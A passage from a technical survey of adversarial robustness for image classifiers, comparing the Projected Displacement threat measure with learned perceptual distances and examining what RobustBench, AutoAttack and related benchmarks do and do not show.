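| Blur | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Digital, such as brightness and contrast | 0.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Weather, such as snow and fog | 0.89 | 2.30 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Threshold | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On average, PD rates even the strongest blur and noise well below its threshold, whereas DreamSim does not. No ℓ∞ budget can allow these corruptions without also allowing unsafe changes, because many corruptions change some pixel by almost its full range. In a photograph of rose hips, Gaussian noise, motion blur, stronger colours and a change of class all had an ℓ∞ norm of 240/255, but their PD threats were 0.82 for the noise, 1.30 for the blur, 0.38 for the colours and 3.16 for the change of class. The motion blur exceeds the threshold, so PD also gives the wrong result for some individual images in categories that look safe on average.

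The measure does worst on weather and digital changes, which at full strength score about as high as replacing the picture. Muthukumar and colleagues reply that these changes remove most of the signal. Another likely reason is that brightening a photograph moves it towards all the brighter photographs in the collection, whatever they show.

The unsafe changes in this test are also very easy to recognize. A new photograph is almost certain to be closer to one of 49,950 stored images than to the single original, even if both show the same class. PD would then rate replacing one lionfish with another lionfish as dangerous. The experiment has no such pairs, so it may show that PD distinguishes a damaged photograph from a different one, not that it detects a change of class.

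The pineapple is a harder case for PD, which would probably rate it as safe, along with most other small objects that replace the one in the label. A change of length 19 can reach a threat of 1 only if a chosen example lies within 38 of the original. For a 224 × 224 image, that means a root-mean-square difference of at most 0.1 per pixel value, which is unusual for unrelated photographs.

### Learned perceptual distances

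Perceptual distances compare what a neural network computes from two images rather than their pixels. One such distance, LPIPS, collects the outputs of a network's internal layers for each image, rescales them into a vector φ(x), and uses the length of φ(x₁) − φ(x₂) as the distance. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) builds a threat model on LPIPS in which the attacker may use any image within a fixed distance of the original.

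For a small change δ, this is a weighted budget. The distance is about ‖Jδ‖, where the matrix J contains the rates at which φ responds to each pixel, so the permitted set is close to an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the image. This approximation gives δ and −δ the same distance, unlike PD, which can give them different values. For larger changes, the permitted set is no longer convex, which makes projection onto it difficult. The strongest attack in the paper maximizes the loss minus a penalty for exceeding the permitted distance, and adjusts the penalty until the result stays within the limit.

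Laidlaw and colleagues checked the distance against human vision by showing people an original and an attacked image for one second each and asking whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. This agreement is strong, but it is between averages for whole attacks, not single images.

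Training against perceptual attacks gave broader robustness. The CIFAR-10 test counted an image only if the network withstood all four attacks used: ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping and recolouring. A network trained on perceptual attacks succeeded on 28% of images, compared with 4% after ℓ2 training and 1% after ℓ∞ training. However, it was less accurate than the ℓ∞-trained network both on clean images (72% compared with 87%) and under ℓ∞ attack (29% compared with 49%). The perceptual attack still reduced its accuracy to 10%.

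These distances can rank two harmless changes by how visible they are, which PD cannot. But they need a trained network, and DreamSim also needs a dataset of human judgements. PD needs only labelled examples, so it can be useful where people have no clear sense of similarity. Its variants lose part of this advantage because PD-S gets its masks from a segmentation network and PD-W uses DreamSim.

The networks also make perceptual distances easy to attack. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes often reverse a metric's ranking of which of two images is more similar to a reference, while people's opinions stay the same. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) measured this for DreamSim, which picked the image that people found more similar 96% of the time. Attacks that changed the reference image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm reduced this to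 46%, and attacks with a limit of 2 reduced it to 1%.

In a separate test, an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 1 moved ImageNet images an average DreamSim distance of about 0.6 from their originals. That is more than twice the threshold of 0.25 in Muthukumar's comparison, so a robustness test with that limit would leave out many invisible perturbations, even though it should include them. PD does not have this weakness, because if every chosen example is at least 38 away, a change of length 1 can alter the threat by at most 0.05.

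One remedy is to make the perceptual distance itself robust. *R-LPIPS* (2023) does this for LPIPS with adversarial training. LipSim also provides certificates. It trains a network to imitate DreamSim, using layers that guarantee that the output never changes by more than the length of the perturbation. Without an attack, one version agrees with people 83% of the time, 13 points less than DreamSim. It has a certificate for a correct choice in 66% of cases at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and in 23% at 108/255. Both radii are small.

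### What PD leaves to its training data, and the lack of defences

Muthukumar and colleagues do not present PD as a replacement for perceptual distances. They note that it is not designed to rank two safe changes or to detect images that belong to no known class. A direction can also look safe because no chosen example lies in that direction.

Because PD relies on examples, it can identify the training image responsible for each change's threat, but a single wrong label can distort the result. If the collection contains a near-copy of a lionfish photograph labeled as another class, D is tiny, and even slight noise may have a large threat. An attacker who can add training examples could plant such an image deliberately. PD also needs the original image's correct label to choose the examples, so it suits testing and training better than screening inputs in a deployed system.

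Muthukumar and colleagues evaluate existing models under PD but do not train or certify one, and they invite others to develop training methods. No one appears to have published such a defence. Adversarial training should be possible, because PGD can use the same rescaling step, although each PGD step would compare the change with tens of thousands of stored images.

Certification looks much harder. The permitted set at a threshold of 1 contains every change shorter than half the distance to the nearest chosen example. If that distance is 38, a certificate would have to cover a ball of radius 19, which is far larger than the balls Cohen's randomized smoothing certified on ImageNet. Such a certificate might also be undesirable, because a ball that large could contain a goldfinch photograph with the bird replaced by a pineapple.

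## What scores on standard robustness benchmarks do and do not show

Researchers still compare most defences by their accuracy within a fixed norm ball, and they usually look up the results on RobustBench. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain that they set up this leaderboard because published robustness figures were often far too high. One defence's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but RobustBench's standard attack reduced it to 18.5%. Running one part of that attack from 30 random starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.4%.

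### How RobustBench scores a model

Every model on a given leaderboard faces the same budget. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has a leaderboard with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5. That ℓ₂ budget lets an attacker change a single pixel value by 127 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. CIFAR-10's ℓ∞ budget limits each change to 8 steps, but an attacker can change all 3,072 values by that much at once, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ₂ length of 1.74.

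The standard attack, AutoAttack, consists of four attacks. Each one runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to flip:

1. PGD with automatically chosen step sizes, which tries to raise the usual training loss.
2. The same search with a loss based on the gaps between the network's outputs. Multiplying all the outputs by a constant does not affect this loss, so a network cannot look robust merely because its outputs have an unusual scale.
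3. FAB, which looks for the shortest perturbation that leads to a chosen wrong class.
4. Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs and no gradients.

The project's documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page, includes an example using the first two attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 46 of them correctly. The first attack caused it to misclassify 19 of those, and the second caused it to misclassify one of the remaining 27, which left 26 correct, or 52%. Ordinary PGD had left 58% correct.

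Croce and colleagues exclude from their leaderboard models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices, and models that solve an optimization problem for every prediction. Such designs often make the attacks fail without making the model more robust. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks, because an attack that doesn't use gradients should not normally succeed where they failed. If outside researchers obtain a lower figure with another attack, the leaderboard shows that figure too.

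RobustBench does not allow randomized classifiers, which excludes randomized smoothing and therefore the certified ellipsoids of ANCER and RANCER. Networks with other kinds of certificate can enter, but the leaderboard ranks them by accuracy under attack. Croce and colleagues chose not to measure certified lower bounds because these often greatly underestimate robustness.

Certified accuracy therefore appears mainly in the papers that propose each method, usually in a table with one column per radius. One row of such a table may combine several networks, as in the ANCER results. Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can also be far apart at the same budget. For CIFAR-10 and an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports 57% certified accuracy with fixed noise, while the best model on RobustBench has 87% robust accuracy. These figures come from different networks, so the gap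 between them does not measure the uncertainty about either network's robustness.

### The best scores in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the scores of all 186 adversarially trained models on these four leaderboards in July 2026. All figures are percentages.

| Images and budget | Number of models | Average robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best model |
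|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.4 | 75.3 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 0.5 | 20 | 76.4 | 87.3 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.1 | 44.8 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.7 | 62.1 | 78.8 |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a modification applied after adversarial training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal values. The best CIFAR-10 score under ℓ∞ has risen by about nine points since 2021, when it was 66.6%. But the newest model in Bunzel's count dates from 2024, and Muthukumar and colleagues say progress on the leaderboard has plateaued.

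Errors on unaltered images also lower robust accuracy. The ImageNet leader misclassifies 21% of unaltered images, and the attack makes it misclassify another 17%. For the CIFAR-10 leader under ℓ∞, the figures are 6% and 18%. The two models' robust accuracies differ by 13 points, but they keep similar shares of their correct answers under attack, 79% and 80%. The perturbation budget on ImageNet is half as large as on CIFAR-10.

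The training causes some of those ordinary mistakes. Bunzel compared the robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and 8.5 points on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons, all on CIFAR, used a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

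### Two classifiers with the same score

Measuring robustness in a single norm can miss differences between classifiers. Consider two linear classifiers, one with the weights 4 and 1 from the earlier examples and the other with weights 3 and 2. Both have a score of 2 at the input. The table gives the smallest change to the input that reaches each classifier's decision boundary.

| What the attacker can change | Weights (4, 1) | Weights (3, 2) |
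|---|---|---|
| Both features, ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both features, ℓ₂ | 0.485 | 0.555 |
| Both features, ℓ₁ | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Only feature 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Only feature 2 | 2 | 1 |

The two classifiers are equally robust under ℓ∞ because the absolute weights add up to 5 in both. The second is more robust under the other two norms and against an attacker who can change only feature 1. The first tolerates a change twice as large from an attacker who can change only feature 2.

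A leaderboard that reported robust accuracy at every ℓ∞ budget would still not distinguish the two classifiers. Suppose both label every input correctly and their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 4. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε flips every input with a score below 5ε, so both have the same robust accuracy at every budget. But if the attacker can change only feature 2, by up to 1, the first classifier keeps 75% of its correct answers and the second keeps 50%.

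### Do rankings carry over to other attacks?

Models' robustness rankings carry over fairly well to new images when the threat model stays the same. Croce and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models on similar images from other sources, using the original perturbation budget, and found that robust accuracy on these images had a clear positive correlation with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Defended models look less robust under other kinds of attack. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths: perturbations bounded in the three usual norms, colour shifts, two kinds of warping, two kinds of change to the JPEG encoding, and perturbations with a limited LPIPS distance. For each type and strength, a model's score is its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained against exactly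 that attack. One leaderboard ranks models by their average score and another by their lowest.

The highest average score was 67.8, but the highest worst-case score was only 3.3. The top three models by worst-case score ranked fourth to sixth by average. Two models shared an architecture and training method, but the one trained against ℓ₂ attacks ranked second by average and the one trained against ℓ∞ attacks ranked seventh. The ℓ∞ model was still the best of all 16 against one of the two kinds of warping. Dai and colleagues do not report a correlation between the rankings for different attack types.

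The worst-case results are worse than random guessing, which reveals a problem with the measure. A program that gives every image the same label is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 under any attack. Its lowest score would be at least 10, so it would easily lead the worst-case leaderboard. Dai and colleagues saw a similar effect during ℓ∞ training. Worst-case scores fell quickly in the first 50 passes through the data, because an untrained network guesses and no attack can make guesses much worse. The low scores do show that every defence has an attack it cannot withstand, but they are a poor basis for ranking because small differences near zero decide the order.

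Some methods that help on the standard leaderboard also fail to help across different attacks. Larger networks tend to score better under a single norm, but when Dai and colleagues trained ResNets of four sizes, the two smaller ones generally scored higher across attacks. Extra training data raised average scores, but for networks trained on LPIPS attacks it clearly lowered worst-case scores against colour shifts and one kind of warping.

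In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues studied the effect of training harder against the standard threat model. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with six attacks not used in training: ℓ₁ perturbations, warping, changes to the JPEG encoding, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise, each optimized to fool the network. As in MultiRobustBench, the scores compare a network's accuracy under an attack with that of networks trained against that attack. Budgets are on the 0–255 pixel scale.

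| Training | ℓ∞ score | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ₂, budget 1,200 | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| ℓ₂, budget 2,400 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ₂, budget 4,800 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Doubling the ℓ∞ training budget from 8 to 16 raised the ℓ∞ score by 6.5 points and lowered the score against unforeseen attacks by 4.7 points. Kang and colleagues also list five networks with weaker adversarial training. Over all 13 networks, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.59, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Among the seven adversarially trained networks in the table, which have the highest ℓ∞ scores, the correlation is −0.64. So the ℓ∞ score separates weak defences from strong ones, but the strong defence with the highest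 ℓ∞ score is one of the worst in this group against unforeseen attacks. But seven networks from two training methods are a small sample, and correlations usually fall when a comparison leaves out the weak models.

Natural changes can also reverse the ranking. In the RobustBench documentation, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 74% of images with heavy artificial fog, while three ℓ∞-trained networks correctly classified between 22% and 39%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across all the corruption types in that test set.

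The pattern extends beyond classification. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues tested 14 models that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene, in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*. They altered only part of each image and measured the errors inside and outside that part. Transformers handled natural corruptions well and adversarial ones badly, while convolutional networks did the opposite. The researchers attribute the transformers' weakness to global attention, which lets every region influence the predictions for every other region.

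They also found that one attack is not enough to measure the damage, because an attack that flips many pixels misses others that a second attack on the same area can flip. Results for *RobustBench*'s own models also depend on the attack when only a few pixels may change. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a new attack succeeded in 455 CIFAR-10 cases that an established one missed, and the established one succeeded in 263 that the new one missed. Running only one would overstate robustness, possibly by different amounts for different models.

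### Altered images that no longer match their labels

RobustBench uses perturbation budgets that are meant to be too small to change an image's true class. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) examined this assumption for CIFAR-10. Their best network had 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. In a small study, people labelled the altered images that had fooled it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from the answers that human accuracy under the attack would level off near 90%, because some altered images no longer match their original labels.

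The same paper fitted curves to show how robust accuracy grows with network size and the amount and quality of training data. These curves also level off at about 90%. If that is the limit, the current leader, at 75%, is about 15 points below it, rather than 25 points below a limit of 100%.

The human score is a limit only for classifiers that label images as people do. RobustBench counts the original label as correct even if the altered image now shows something else, so a network could exceed the human score through excessive invariance, which Tramèr and colleagues found in robust MNIST models. A score of 95% would be a reason to inspect the altered images before treating the result as an improvement.

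The 90% estimate is also uncertain, because the study was small and its images came from attacks on a single network. An attack designed to change what people see, like those on MNIST digits, might find label-changing images near more of the originals and so lower the limit. The fitted curves agree with the 90% estimate, but they extrapolate well beyond any existing network, which weakens that support. Neither estimate applies to CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, because their images are different and ImageNet also uses a smaller budget.

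### The dispute over norm balls

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a 2018 paper by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, is the best-known criticism of norm balls as a model of real attackers. They argue that real attackers rarely need their changes to be imperceptible. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Kang and colleagues add that attackers adapt, as when online advertisers alter the pixels of their adverts to get past blockers that learned from the previous generation of adverts.

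Andrew Cullen and colleagues extended the criticism to proofs in a 2025 position paper, *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. They argue that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes and that the word "guaranteed" can lead users to expect more safety than the proof provides. Both criticisms apply to UCAN's certificates, which do not cover the deployed system. Even a sound certificate can certify a wrong label if someone altered the input before certification.

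Defenders of the standard test accept part of this criticism. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and say a good score does not guarantee safety in use. They argue that the leaderboard makes defences comparable, is hard to game and sets a minimum that any robust model should meet.

Comparability is the strongest of these arguments. Before RobustBench, each team chose its own attack, and the defence whose accuracy fell from 52.4% to 7.4% shows how unreliable the resulting figures could be. Using the same attack and budget for every model solved much of that problem. But the comparison is fair only between models built for the same purpose. The leaderboard includes networks designed to be small, to train quickly or to have budgets suited to each image, and it ranks them all by accuracy at the standard budget.

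The rules make it hard to score well by merely obstructing the attack. They cannot stop developers from fitting a model closely to the threat model, because the benchmark rewards this. Kang's networks had higher ℓ∞ scores and less robustness to other attacks without obstructing the attack. AutoAttack is also public and fixed, so a team can try many versions of a defence and submit the one that does best against it. Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks partly for this reason, but this safeguard works only if someone takes the time to design one.

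The claim about a minimum holds when the attacker can make every change in the ball and none of those changes alters the true class. An attacker who controls every pixel of an uploaded photograph meets the first condition, so a model that fails at 8/255 is unsafe against that attacker unless the altered image shows something else. A fraudster who cannot change the age of an account does not meet the first condition. If an attacker can change only feature 2, the classifier with weights 4 and 1 is a better choice than the one with weights 3 and 2, because both fail the ℓ∞ test at 0.5 but the first tolerates twice as large a change in that feature.

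There is also a serious argument against testing every model against every attack. Croce and colleagues recall that DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, was criticised for averaging over attacks when the worst one matters, testing models under threat models they were not trained for, and using excessively large perturbations. Tests of unforeseen attacks deliberately use threat models that the model was not trained for. This is a legitimate way to study what happens when an attacker does something the defence was not designed for, but a poor result does not show that the defence failed at what its developers promised.

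### What a fuller benchmark would need

The easiest addition to benchmarks would be a report of how robustness differs between inputs. MultiRobustBench already searches for the smallest change to each image that causes an error, which it uses to calculate accuracy at 20 strengths. Publishing the sizes of those changes would show how many images fail under very small ones, even when a model's average is good, and grouping them by class would show whether cats account for most of the failures.

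To test robustness in different directions, benchmark organizers could run a fixed set of restricted attacks on every model. For images, the attacks could be restricted to the frequency bands that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used, or to one region of the image. For tabular data, they could have separate limits for raising and lowering each feature, and rules for valid records like those in TabularBench. The organizers should still search the whole perturbation ball, because that search can find weak directions that nobody thought to list.

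Defenders must not choose the attacks used to score their own models. If they could, the owner of the classifier with weights 4 and 1 would choose changes to feature 2, and the owner of the other classifier would choose changes to feature 1. Organizers could publish the attack sets before anyone submits a model and require the standard score alongside the new ones. A team that believes its application needs different limits could propose a new set, with evidence about how hard each change is for an attacker. The organizers would then test older models on that set too, so that a new model could not win a category by being the only entry.

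Dai and colleagues offer a useful compromise for readers concerned about particular attacks: visitors to their website can select those attacks and recalculate the scores, but the official ranking stays the same. An average over attack types still implicitly weights them. Adding ten more ℓ∞ variants, for example, would favour models trained for ℓ∞. Showing the separate scores first would make the weighting less important, and including a classifier that always gives the same answer would help identify measures that reward guessing.

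Publishing the attacks lets developers train against them. Kang and colleagues ask researchers not to use their six test attacks in training, but this relies on good faith. A stricter benchmark would keep some attacks secret until submissions close and then release them so that others can check the results, though it would need new attacks for each round.

Certificates could be included in the same comparison if the organizers counted an image only when its certified region contains the whole published attack set. A larger certified volume would not improve the score by itself. The certificate would also have to cover the complete system, including any step that chooses noise for each input.

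People would need to check a sample of the successful attacks and count separately the images whose true class had changed. Muthukumar and colleagues have adapted AutoAttack to Projected Displacement and used it on RobustBench models, but Projected Displacement would allow some edits that change the true class, so it cannot replace the human check.

Computing time is the main practical obstacle to testing models against a full collection of attacks. MultiRobustBench ran 2,880 evaluations for 16 small-image models, and Dai and colleagues found that the procedure takes a great deal of computation for large networks and for datasets such as ImageNet. A faster version could run the standard attack on every model and the full collection only on the top scorers. This would bias the selection, since Kang's results suggest that the models with the best ℓ∞ scores may not do best against other attacks.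 Choosing some models from the ℓ₂ leaderboard and some from further down the list would reduce the bias.
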